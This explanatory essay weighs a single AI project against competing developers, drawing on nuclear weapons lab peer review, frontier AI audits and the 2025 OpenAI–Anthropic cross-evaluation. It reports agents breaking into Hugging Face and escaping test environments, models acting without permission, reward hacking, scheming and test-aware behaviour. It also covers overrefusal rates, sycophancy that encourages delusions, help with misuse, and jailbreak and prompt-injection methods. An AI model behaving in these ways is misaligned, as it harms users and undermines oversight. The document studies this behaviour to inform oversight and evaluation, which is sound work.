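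Armstrong and colleagues' model has no inspector to check the teams' safety, and adding one changes the result. In the earlier example, the teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, and each knows the other's. Suppose an inspector disqualifies any team whose safety is below 0.9. The weaker team can now score at most 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3. The stronger team can take full precautions and still score 0.5, so the chance of disaster falls from 70% to zero with both teams still in the race. If the teams were closer in capability, the stronger one might have to drop below full safety, but never below 0.9.

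An effective inspector could therefore achieve much of what a merger would. But the inspector has to know how careful each team is before either finishes, so a competitor that can test only released models would be too late. The racing model supports inspection during development at least as much as it supports a single project, and neither depends on competitors criticising one another's products.

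### More developers, more chances of a disaster

The racing model assumes that only the winner can build a dangerous AI. The other objection to multiple projects is that every extra developer adds a source of danger, and it holds even if none of them rushes. If a single project had a 5% chance of building a disastrous system, scrutiny by rivals would have to cut each developer's chance to about 1.7% for three developers to be as safe together.

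That calculation treats the developers' mistakes as independent. If all three train their models the same way and would make the same mistake, the second and third add little danger but also little scrutiny, because they share the blind spot. If their methods differ, each adds a new way to fail and another chance to notice the others' failures, so the number of developers alone doesn't show whether a single project is safer.

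The number of systems may affect the risk more than the number of organizations does. A single project that trained five frontier models, each with an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster, would have about a 23% chance of causing at least one. Merging developers reduces this risk only if the merged project trains fewer models or trains them more carefully. The facility that Hausenloy and colleagues propose would stop building whenever it could not prove its latest model safe, but Aschenbrenner wants the leaders of his project "to build AGI, and to build it fast".

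### Why the United States founded a second weapons laboratory

Los Alamos, in New Mexico, designed the first atomic bombs, and in 1952 the government established a competing laboratory at Livermore, California. According to the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015), the physicist Edward Teller and others felt that Los Alamos was doing too little to develop a hydrogen bomb. The founders also expected a second team of equal skill to stimulate the first and to reduce the risk of groupthink and blind spots. (NNSA is the National Nuclear Security Administration, the federal agency that oversees the laboratories.)

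Livermore's founders told it to pursue designs unlike those of Los Alamos. The first few failed in tests in 1953 and 1954, but by 1955 its designs were succeeding. *Warhead politics*, an MIT thesis on the two laboratories, attributes their different strategies to military demand, congressional support for competition, and an informal rule against duplicating each other's work. A single AI project that wanted its teams to have different blind spots might need a similar rule, because teams that copied whatever worked best would soon resemble each other.

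Los Alamos and Livermore held more than 50 formal design competitions during the Cold War. These produced smaller warheads and safer ones, as well as a type of explosive that is less likely to go off by accident. Los Alamos scientists also showed that a prominent Livermore idea, an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear bomb, would not work. Rival AI companies can check each other's work in much the same way, although both laboratories worked for the same government.

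The rivalry also sped up weapons development. Washington Monthly reports that scientists at Los Alamos thought Livermore radical and potentially dangerous, while those at Livermore thought Los Alamos stodgy. Historians nevertheless think the rancour was probably worthwhile, because the competition produced the hydrogen bomb sooner. That is a concern for anyone who wants a single AI project in order to slow development, since two teams competing for the project's chips and prestige could bring back some of the haste that the merger was meant to remove.

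### How the laboratories check each other

The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, after 1,032 explosions. Until then, a test usually exposed a bad design. Afterwards the laboratories depended on computer simulations, and checking each other's work became much more important. The National Academies committee estimated that each laboratory takes part in about 800 reviews a year. About half are internal, and the rest include experts from other laboratories or from outside the weapons complex.

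Reviews by the other laboratory are useful because the two laboratories use different computer codes and different models of how plutonium behaves. If both laboratories predict that a warhead will work, scientists trust the result more. If their predictions differ, the laboratories look for the reason, and both learn something about the physics. An AI project could do the same by having two teams measure a model's dangerous capabilities with tests they had written separately.

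The most formal check is an annual report on every type of nuclear weapon. President Clinton ordered it in 1995, and Congress required it by law in its defence legislation for 2003. *The Annual Assessment Reporting Process* (Shalles, 2020) describes how it works at Los Alamos. By 30 September each year, the laboratory's director must send a letter to the secretaries of energy and defense and to the Nuclear Weapons Council, which coordinates the two departments. The letter covers, among other things, whether the United States needs to resume nuclear testing to resolve any problem.

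Two groups of sceptics advise the director before the letter goes out:

- A red team, whose job is to challenge the assessments, reads the drafts and interviews staff. Its members come from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, a third laboratory that makes the non-nuclear parts.
- Four teams from Livermore assess the B61 bomb and three warheads for which Los Alamos is responsible, running their own models of each weapon.

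By law, the director must summarize both groups' findings in the letter, even if the director disagrees with them, and the president must forward the letter to Congress by 15 March. Few AI companies hold themselves to a rule this strict, although Anthropic's publication of outside comments on its sabotage risk report is similar in spirit.

Outsiders found errors that the laboratories had missed. The National Academies committee heard that a reviewer from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, who had never worked on weapons systems, spotted a mathematical error in a safety signal that Sandia's own reviews had overlooked. The US Air Force then made changes to reduce the problem. In another case, someone who had worked with nuclear fuel but not weapons suggested a better way to study plutonium ageing, and both design laboratories adopted it. These examples support internal review but also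 suggest that a project should not rely on people who all have the same training.

### What the National Academies found

The 2015 study concluded that peer review at the weapons laboratories was healthy and robust, while design competition was not. The committee found that Los Alamos and Livermore lacked general written rules on when to hold a review, whom to include and how to respond to the findings, and that Sandia used too few outside experts. But it judged that reviews by real competitors increased confidence in the weapons, and it recommended that Los Alamos and Livermore keep using different methods so that they could continue to check each other.

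Some current and former directors say the teams that assess the other laboratory's weapons succeed because the arrangement has "no winner and no loser". The reviewers report only to the director who asked for the assessment, and no funding depends on the outcome. In the racing model's terms, this keeps enmity low, so scientists have less reason to hide problems from each other.

More was at stake in the mid-2000s, when Los Alamos and Livermore competed to design a new warhead. Each criticized the other's design in a large meeting attended by defence officials and the agency that would choose the winner. The criticism improved both designs. But the National Academies committee found that airing it so early, before that audience, left deep resentment at both laboratories and a mistrust of the agency that persisted in 2015. Livermore won, and Congress then cancelled the programme before anyone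 had built a prototype. The committee recommended that future competitors first criticize each other's work privately and have a chance to respond.

Full design competitions had stopped in 1992. Since then, the Defense Department had not asked for any fundamentally new warheads, and Congress had restricted work on new designs for much of the time. The committee warned that within a decade or so no scientist or engineer at the design laboratories would have hands-on experience of designing and testing a nuclear weapon. It wanted the government to hold regular competitions in which the laboratories built prototypes that would never enter service. Congress addressed the subject in a December 2017 provision headed "Nuclear Warhead Design Competition", which appears in the notes to the U.S. Code (2021).

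This record gives some support to Davidson and Hadshar's objection that a single project's internal checks last only as long as the policy behind them. Design competition lapsed once the government no longer needed new designs. In the 1990s, separate teams from the two sides spent years thoroughly examining the W76 warhead, but smaller reviews that people found less cumbersome later replaced this approach. Annual review has lasted much longer, probably in part because Congress required it by law. A legislature that wanted lasting rivalry inside an AI project would be wise to require it by law too, and to guarantee each team enough chips to train its own models.

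### What a second laboratory can't supply

A single agency sponsors and oversees both Los Alamos and Livermore, and both design weapons for the same military customer. Senior staff from the Navy's missile programme told the National Academies committee about cases in which the Air Force or Navy did not make changes that reviewers had recommended, perhaps because of cost. A rival company can publish its warnings if they are ignored, while an internal reviewer can usually only complain to somebody higher up in the same organization.

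Each director under review also has some control over the questions, because the director specifies which issues the other laboratory's team should assess. A director who wants to know the truth will choose the difficult issues, but one who wants to avoid trouble could leave something out, unless the red team or a government official notices. A single AI project could avoid this problem by letting its reviewers choose what to examine, much as a competitor does.

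Inspectors with a different employer can make up for some of these weaknesses. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* describes the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent agency that Congress created to advise the Department of Energy on the safety and security of its nuclear defence facilities. The Senate confirms the board's members, but their role is to advise, so the department's leaders still decide whether to act on their advice.

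Because of secrecy, these checks have no public audience. One laboratory's assessments of the other's weapons are for the director's use, and the letter that summarizes them goes to officials and Congress. In the AI industry, a competitor's criticism can drive away a company's customers or start a public argument. A single project's reviewers would lack that influence if their findings were classified, and a worried employee would have few places to take her concerns. An audience also has drawbacks, though, as the resentment over the warhead competition showed.

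Close cooperation can also reduce the differences that make a second opinion useful. Staff and managers now move between the weapons laboratories, and officials encourage the two design laboratories to share computer codes and methods. Some observers told the National Academies committee that this could compromise the laboratories' independence. An article by Los Alamos National Laboratory says its ties with Livermore have never been closer and presents this as a strength. That closeness helps with routine reviews, but if both laboratories used the same code, they would make the same errors.

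The hardest problem for internal rivalry to solve is that both sides may want the same thing. Los Alamos and Livermore competed hard over whose new warhead the government should choose, but neither had much reason to argue that it should choose none. Peter Visclosky, the congressman whose subcommittee would have had to fund the warhead, complained that little thought had gone into why the country needed one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Livermore is picked to build new H-bomb*. Two teams inside a single AI project would have good reasons to find faults in each other's models, but neither would gain from showing that the project should stop, so someone whose budget did not depend on the project would have to make that case.

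## The view that independent evaluators, not competitors, should do the checking

Some people would leave the checking to organizations that build no frontier models, because a reviewer inside a project depends on its budget and a competitor has its own product to sell. They argue that competitors see too little of each other's work, profit from bad news about each other, and may keep quiet when a scandal would hurt them all. Independent evaluators avoid some of these problems, but in 2026 the companies being evaluated still controlled much of what the evaluators saw.

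### What a competitor can and can't see

A competitor can test released models, read system cards and hire former staff, and it can also learn a little from leaks and press reports. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which AI agents had gone beyond what independent evaluators considered acceptable. A competitor can't do much with such a report because it can't reproduce the incidents.

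Competitors cannot see a company's training runs, its unreleased models, the agents it uses internally or the monitors meant to catch those agents misbehaving. Some of the worst behaviour of 2026 occurred in these hidden areas. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company found that their tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the set-up used for ChatGPT. This is good news for ordinary users, but a competitor testing the public product would probably miss the problem.

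Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an agent attacks something in 1 of every 200 runs inside the company and 1 of every 20,000 in the public product. Someone who watches 1,000 runs inside the company has a 99% chance of seeing at least one attack, while a competitor that tries the product 1,000 times has about a 5% chance.

Apollo Research adds that many risks depend as much on the controls around a model as on the model itself, for example whether the company's monitors cover every place it uses the model. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, which Apollo Research has studied with OpenAI. An evaluator with access to a model's private reasoning may notice this, but a competitor usually lacks that access.

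Published safety results are not enough for outsiders to check a company's work. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely gives the exact conditions of a test or reveals whether the company softened or withheld bad findings.

In November, Altman said that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic really knew what the other was doing, which is consistent with this account. He added that a "race dynamic in the fog of war" was bad, according to TheWrap. He had a motive to raise doubts about Anthropic's safety, because he was speaking the day before its expected stock market debut, when such doubts could have cost it money. But he said the same about Anthropic's knowledge of OpenAI.

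Elon Musk of xAI has proposed that competing developers test one another's models before release. Competitors would then see dangerous models sooner, but they would still not know how the developer trained them or used them internally. Each company would also learn how capable the other's next model was. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, bitter rivals take more risks when they know one another's capabilities.

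### When competitors exaggerate and when they keep quiet

A company that finds fault with a competitor's model may win some of the competitor's customers, so it has reason to publish the most damaging true result it can find. If each of 20 fair tests has a 5% chance of making a sound model look bad by luck, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one will. A competitor could publish that result and leave out the other 19 without lying. An evaluator with no product to sell has less reason to do this, and could remove the suspicion of selective reporting by announcing its tests in advance and publishing every result.

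The opposite danger is that a competitor stays silent about a flaw it finds. Suppose Anthropic discovers a flaw in an OpenAI model. Publishing would bring Anthropic new business worth 10 but cost it 3 because some customers would lose confidence in AI altogether, so it would gain 7 overall. If Anthropic's own model has the same flaw, OpenAI will point this out and few customers will switch, so Anthropic would lose 3 and gain little. Anthropic might keep quiet even if its own model does not have the flaw, because the scandal could bring in new rules that cost every company 12, more than the new business is worth.

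AI companies were close to this position in the autumn of 2026. Fladgate recounts that by the end of September, Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all confirmed that their models had escaped from test environments. None of them could attack the others over this without being asked about its own models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still cited the Hugging Face break-in in an essay that month, but he used it to argue that the whole industry, including Anthropic, should slow down.

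### Writing the rules together

Competitors that write safety rules together have another reason to go easy on each other. On 15 September OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that the three were exploring a self-regulatory body like the one that oversees American brokers and investment firms. They hoped to launch it, without government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

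李's Chinese summary of that last report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, gives the planned name as the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would support testing by outsiders before a model's release, set rules for reporting incidents, work out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. The working group had not decided whether the body should also test models itself, which a centre in the US Commerce Department already does.

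The White House had considered a public-private regulator, but the idea stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. Officials told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

By mid-November, there was little public sign of agreed standards. Altman was still calling for them, and OpenAI told NPR that none existed for embedded evaluations. That month OpenAI and Anthropic signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security", which commits them to follow common technical standards and allow some independent testing. Google and Meta did not sign, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

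Common rules can raise the standard of the most careless company, but they also remove the differences that let one company be judged against another. If every developer agrees to test for two weeks, each can tell its critics that it met the standard. German carmakers once used technical meetings to agree not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required.

The plan to accredit auditors would also give the companies under examination a say in who examines them. Candidates for scientific adviser to the new body included Beth Barnes, the founder and head of METR, although the organizers had not yet approached everyone on their list. If she accepted, she would be advising the companies' joint body while METR tested those companies. Some people in the industry worried instead that the standards might keep out smaller competitors, especially developers of open-source models.

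Competition law complicates this, because an agreement to delay a model for safety can look much like an agreement to restrict supply. Lehane said the companies needed no antitrust waiver and compared their work to cooperation between airlines. Amodei thought they would need a narrow waiver. A lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to make their products worse and improve them more slowly, according to Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for regulation, since this might protect their position.

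Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrower solution, a bill that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. It became part of the annual defence bill, but in September Claims Journal rated the chances of any AI proposal passing that year as slim. Under the White House Accord, the companies are to meet regularly to set safety standards. The Center for AI Safety suggests this might work as a waiver in practice, though a voluntary accord may not protect the companies from private lawsuits.

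An independent evaluator could avoid part of this problem. Each company could report its incidents to the evaluator without telling its competitors, and the evaluator could warn all the companies about a fault they share.

### What a full audit would involve

Brundage and colleagues make the most detailed proposal for independent evaluators. They define frontier AI auditing as third parties rigorously checking a developer's practices and its safety and security claims, using secure access to information that isn't public. Several of them work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would probably get more work if companies adopted the plan.

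An audit would cover the whole company, including its decisions about safety, its information security and its internal use of AI. Auditors would look at four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks;
- unintended behaviour by the AI system;
- theft of models or user data;
- social harms such as addiction to AI.

An audit deserves more confidence when the auditors have to take less on trust. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels. The first is roughly the best that companies allow today, and the paper recommends it as a minimum for all developers no more than about a year behind the most advanced. The second is the near-term goal for the leading developers. At this level, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's own statements and assess the company more broadly. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. At the fourth,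 auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company.

A developer might claim that it monitors every agent it uses internally. For a low level of assurance, an auditor might read the company's description of its monitors and test one of them. For a higher level, the auditor might compare the monitoring records with the computing power the agents used, and interview the engineers. For the highest level, the auditor would have to show that nobody could have run agents on machines missing from the records.

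Auditors would need to see model internals, training processes, governance records and how the company allocates its computing power. To protect trade secrets, the audit team could have only a few members read the most sensitive material, on site. The public might get only a summary or redacted report, but the company's executives and board would receive the full version. Each finding would list its assumptions and lapse when they no longer held, because a developer can change a model within days.

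Brundage and colleagues propose safeguards for auditors' independence. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and the AI industry. Standard contracts would prevent a company from shopping around for a friendly auditor. Companies could correct factual errors in a draft report but not influence its conclusions. A non-profit body would supervise the auditors and could revoke their accreditation, and government would approve its standards.

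The paper also recommends urgent work on new ways to pay auditors, since a company that pays for its own audit has some influence over the result. To persuade companies to accept audits, it recommends that governments require audits when buying AI for sensitive uses and settle what insurers may exclude from coverage. These incentives would be weaker for a single national project, because the government would be both its main customer and its owner.

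### What companies allowed in 2026

Until late 2026, outside evaluators mostly worked on terms that left developers with much of the control. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave it access to the model's raw reasoning and to a version without safeguards. But METR (2026) disclosed that it worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published.

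Besides access, evaluators need enough people and time, which the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in lacked. Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher from another non-profit, had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organization is suing OpenAI over copyright. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, and Greenblatt said the results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

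The embedded assessments that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in the autumn promise more.

| Evaluator and company | What it examines | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI chooses which staff it may speak to |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by rewarding successful attempts) | Narrower than METR's own proposal, which envisaged a broad survey |
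| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR at Anthropic | Risk levels, incidents and safety practices | No access to user data, legal matters or model architecture |
| Accenture at Anthropic | How Anthropic builds and deploys its models | Anthropic pays for the work |

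Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, has published unusually detailed terms for its pilot with OpenAI. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff get six weeks from early December with a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only. OpenAI approves the individual staff members and decides whether to grant any requests for more access. Transluce will publicly report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

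OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove trade secrets and other non-public information from Transluce's report. Transluce may say publicly if the removals affected its conclusions, and it will give the complete version to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The board would then know about a flaw in an unreleased model even if the public didn't, but this is useful only if the board acts on it.

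Apollo Research's terms allow OpenAI to ask for the removal of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. However, under a rule quoted by Zvi, Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, which could keep important information from the public. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. According to Boise State Public Radio, an employee whom OpenAI has not approved can still contact the assessors, but they must tell OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. This requirement would discourage many worried employees from coming forward.

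Zvi points out that none of the four groups at OpenAI is responsible for checking whether the company follows its own safety commitments. Mikita Balesni, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, saw outside auditors haggling with the company over small improvements in access, even though Altman had already promised them the kind of access employees have. OpenAI says it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

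*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI published its own principles for outside assessors, which include time to fix problems before publication. A delay makes sense for a security hole that criminals could exploit, but less sense for a finding that the company's managers ignored a warning.

METR's agreement with Anthropic looks broader. Punto Informatico, an Italian news site, reports that six METR staff get access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and that Anthropic employees may share almost anything with them. Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing and can ask for redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance.

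Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture raises more doubts about independence. The two companies already have a joint business group, and each expects to spend at least $1 billion on AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Punto Informatico reports that Anthropic's evaluators must be independent and should not, for example, own its shares or receive funding from it. That is hard to reconcile with the payments to Accenture, unless the rule applies only to some of Anthropic's three classes of evaluators.

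Evaluators and developers have ties besides money. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire reportedly declined. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI except to cover computing and equipment. METR was also unpaid when it assessed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text, as Tom's Guide notes.

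### Why evaluators still need several developers

Critics could see how restrictive OpenAI's terms were partly because Anthropic had offered METR better ones. If there were only one developer, it would negotiate with all the evaluators, and nobody could point to another developer that allowed more.

Evaluators also need to test several developers' models to interpret their results. Gray Swan, an AI security start-up, measured how often models engage in reward hacking, or getting a high score by exploiting a gap in the test without doing the task. Across 25 scenarios, UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates.

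The result for GPT-6.2 Astra shows that cheating in half of all attempts, as Grok did, isn't normal for this kind of AI. If Grok had been the only model available, its developer could have said that it was. Small differences between the leading models mean less, because a single scenario in which a model always cheats would add 4 percentage points to its score.

Google did much better on Gray Swan's prompt injection test, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page. The attacks succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time, the best result, and against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Google could truthfully advertise this result, and OpenAI could advertise the one from the earlier test. An independent evaluator that publishes both gives customers a fairer picture than either company would.

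Gray Swan says it pays for its public assessments itself and controls the conclusions. It has also developed 12 new safety tests with Nvidia, whose models it rates, so it has the kind of tie critics object to in Accenture's case.

Having several developers also makes an evaluator harder to pressure. If four developers each provide a quarter of its income, offending one loses it 25%, whereas a harsh report could put it out of business if a single project provides all of its income. Donations could replace that income, but the project could still refuse to let the evaluator back in, and the evaluator's staff would then have no other frontier models on which to keep up their skills.

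METR has shown how one evaluator can work with several companies at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk that AI agents inside these companies might start operating without permission. A developer that refused to join would have to explain why it refused when its competitors had agreed. If a country had only one AI project, a law could force it to admit evaluators, but they would have little to compare it with except its own earlier models and whatever foreign developers let them see.

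## What happened when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in what OpenAI called the first major exercise of its kind. The exercise is the best public evidence on whether a competitor finds what a developer has missed. Each developer said it already knew about or was working on most of the weaknesses the other company reported. The newer findings came mainly from running one company's tests on both companies' models, which showed that the models sometimes fail in different ways.

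### How the companies arranged it

Anthropic ran its tests in June and early July 2025. Both companies studied OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Of these, o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answer directly, and the two Claude models can do either.

Each company tested the other's models through the public API, and each relaxed some of its own models' safety filters that would have interfered with the tests. Neither let the other test an unreleased model. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August, after Anthropic had finished testing but before either company published its results, so the public learned about weaknesses in models that OpenAI was already replacing.

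OpenAI could examine Anthropic's models more fully than Anthropic could examine OpenAI's. OpenAI could read Claude's reasoning and published extracts from it, while Anthropic left out tests that needed private reasoning text. Anthropic also left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because Anthropic's tools did not work well with the API that o3-pro needed.

The companies exchanged results before publishing, which Bowman and colleagues say was meant to reduce the chance of major misunderstandings. An early look lets a developer correct mistakes, but also lets it ask for gentler wording. Each company nevertheless published results that favoured its competitor, and these are easier to believe than results that favour its own models. Anthropic reported that o3 and o4-mini were, overall, at least as well aligned as its own models, and OpenAI reported that Claude handled conflicts between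 instructions better than any OpenAI model.

### What Anthropic found

Anthropic did most of its testing with an automated auditor, an AI system that examines another by talking to it. The auditor was a version of Claude Opus 4 without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Starting from 250 prompts, it played the user and made up the setting, such as a company's files or a city's water system. A second copy of Claude Opus 4 scored each conversation for behaviour such as helping with misuse. The scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. Researchers also reviewed results by hand.

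The judge was not told which model it was scoring, though in rare cases a model named itself. It might still have scored answers that resembled its own more highly, but that would have helped the Claude models, so it can't explain why o3 did well. Bowman and colleagues warn that the absolute scores mean little because they depend on a fairly arbitrary set of starting prompts. Clear differences in score between models, however, generally matched differences a reader could notice.

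The models differed most on misuse. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave detailed help with requests about drugs, weapons and terrorist attacks. A direct request was usually enough, although the auditor sometimes had to retry or offer a flimsy excuse, such as that the request was for research. Claude Opus 4 did many of the same things but resisted more, while Claude Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3.

One simulated case involved a 68-year-old widow with conservative investments. GPT-4.1, playing an adviser to a wealth management firm, proposed moving her into risky funds that would raise the firm's fees from about 0.97% of her savings to between 2.6% and 3.2%. The judge's summary put the increase at more than 3 percentage points, but the figures imply 1.6 to 2.2. GPT-4.1 had reached the higher number only by adding other charges. The behaviour was just as bad with the smaller increase, but the error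 shows why someone needs to read the transcripts as well as the automated summaries.

Anthropic also tested for sycophancy (excessive agreement with or praise for the user). Every model except o3 struggled with it to some degree. In the worst cases, models encouraged simulated users who seemed to be having delusions. They usually disagreed at first and suggested getting help, then became more encouraging after users ignored their advice for a few turns. Single-question tests would miss this shift. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 encouraged such users most often, but even o3 once accepted a cancer patient's increasingly implausible story that her doctor was poisoning her.

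Anthropic's other results were more mixed:

- o3 refused harmless requests more often than the other models, but still in only about 4% of these deliberately extreme scenarios. The figure for Claude Sonnet 4 was below 1%.
- All six models occasionally reported apparent wrongdoing to outsiders without permission. Claude Opus 4 did so most often, by a modest margin.
- The auditor often failed to set up its tests of deception and self-preservation properly, so Anthropic published no scores for them.

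Anthropic also tested how well the models could carry out sabotage without being noticed, and judged that none succeeded often enough to cause acute concern.

A second auditor, based on Claude Sonnet 4, received no starting prompts and had to find weaknesses itself. It held many short conversations, while the first auditor held long ones. OpenAI's models again helped with misuse somewhat more readily than the Claude models, but this time o3 did no better than Claude. Anthropic's two auditors gave different results for how o3 compared with Claude.

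### What OpenAI found

OpenAI covered four subjects: conflicting instructions, attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules, invented facts, and scheming.

The first set of tests checked whether a model puts the deploying company's instructions above a user's. In one test, OpenAI hid a password in the company's instructions, and simulated users tried to extract it. The two Claude models and o3 all scored a perfect 1.000. Claude also did best when users tried over several turns to talk a model out of its instructions.

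Claude did less well against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to produce forbidden content. OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions and disguised each in about 20 ways, for example by translating it or adding distracting rules. Asking about the past worked best on Claude, which might refuse to explain how to do something harmful but then describe how people used to do it. OpenAI's o3 resisted this better, though it had trouble with requests written in code. OpenAI's automated grader scored Claude below o3 and o4-mini, but after checking many of the errors by hand, OpenAI concluded that the grader's mistakes explained most of the gap.

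The refusal rate of up to 70% came from tests of whether models invent facts. OpenAI did not let the models search the web, and its own models nearly always tried to answer the short factual questions. Both Claude models refused about a third of the history questions, and on music Opus 4 refused 62% and Sonnet 4 refused 81%. When they answered questions about music and entertainment, Opus 4 was right half the time and Sonnet 4 a quarter of the time. Out of 100 such questions, Opus 4 would therefore get about 19 right and 19 wrong, and Sonnet 4 about 5 right and 14 wrong.

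Claude's caution did not make the answers it gave more reliable than o3's. OpenAI found that the ratio of correct to incorrect answers was roughly the same for o3 and both Claude models. In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, if o3 answered all of them and got 50 right, while Claude answered 30 and got 15 right, Claude would make 35 fewer false statements but also give 35 fewer correct answers. Claude's approach is better only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good, which is probably true for a doctor's question and false for a pub quiz. OpenAI added that the test becomes almost trivial once models can look things up.

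The scheming tests, which OpenAI designed with Apollo Research, put models in 13 situations where dishonesty would help them. In one, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that would later have been very useful. OpenAI ran each situation 100 times per model. Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates of scheming, while Opus 4 with reasoning switched on and o4-mini did poorly. Overall, the two companies' models had almost the same results.

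A perfect score in one of these situations is weaker evidence than it looks. A model that schemes in 1% of runs has a 37% chance of not scheming in any of 100 runs (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Both companies' models also sometimes noticed they were being tested, and may have behaved better because of it.

### What was new

In one OpenAI test, each model acted as a maths tutor and was told to guide a student towards the answer without giving it away. Simulated users then argued for the full solution. Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 both resisted most of these arguments. When they gave in, o3 was more likely to accept an appeal to authority or sympathy, such as a request on behalf of a blind student, while Sonnet 4 was more likely to believe that the rules had changed during the conversation.

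Neither company could have seen this contrast by testing only its own models. The contrast also gives each company something to work on, since the other's model shows that a model can resist that kind of argument. But the most effective argument, a calm message from someone claiming to be a fellow tutor evaluating the lesson, fooled all but one of the models. Because nearly all the models had this weakness, comparing them would not make it look unusual.

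OpenAI also found a difference in how the models reason about deceiving people. When o3 planned to lie, it usually wrote this explicitly in its reasoning text, which would help anyone monitoring it. Opus 4 often reasoned in much the same way but avoided words associated with lying. The finding was potentially useful to Anthropic, although OpenAI based it on extracts and did not report how often either pattern occurred. OpenAI could make the comparison only because it had access to Claude's reasoning.

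Anthropic knew to test OpenAI's models for leaking information about apparent wrongdoing because it had first seen Claude do this in its own tests. It found the behaviour in all the OpenAI models it tested. OpenAI said it valued Anthropic's testing in several specialised areas, including this one, because they went beyond the areas it prioritised itself.

### What the developers already knew

OpenAI said the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched its own research priorities. It was already working on sycophancy and on stopping its models from giving illicit advice, and it had reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were easier to jailbreak than its reasoning models. Anthropic said OpenAI's results gave it new evidence about continuing problems. Neither company, in describing what it had learned, reported a serious flaw that had surprised it.

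A developer has reason to say it already knew about a weakness, and outsiders can't check whether it did. But even if OpenAI did know how readily GPT-4.1 helped with dangerous requests, the exercise was useful to its customers, who could now read detailed examples from researchers with no reason to play the problem down.

| Result | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 help with misuse | Known problem, with new detail | OpenAI was already working on it, but Anthropic found them more permissive than expected |
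| Models encourage delusions | Known problem, with new detail | Both companies were already trying to reduce sycophancy |
| OpenAI's reasoning models are usually more robust | Known | OpenAI had found the same in its own tests |
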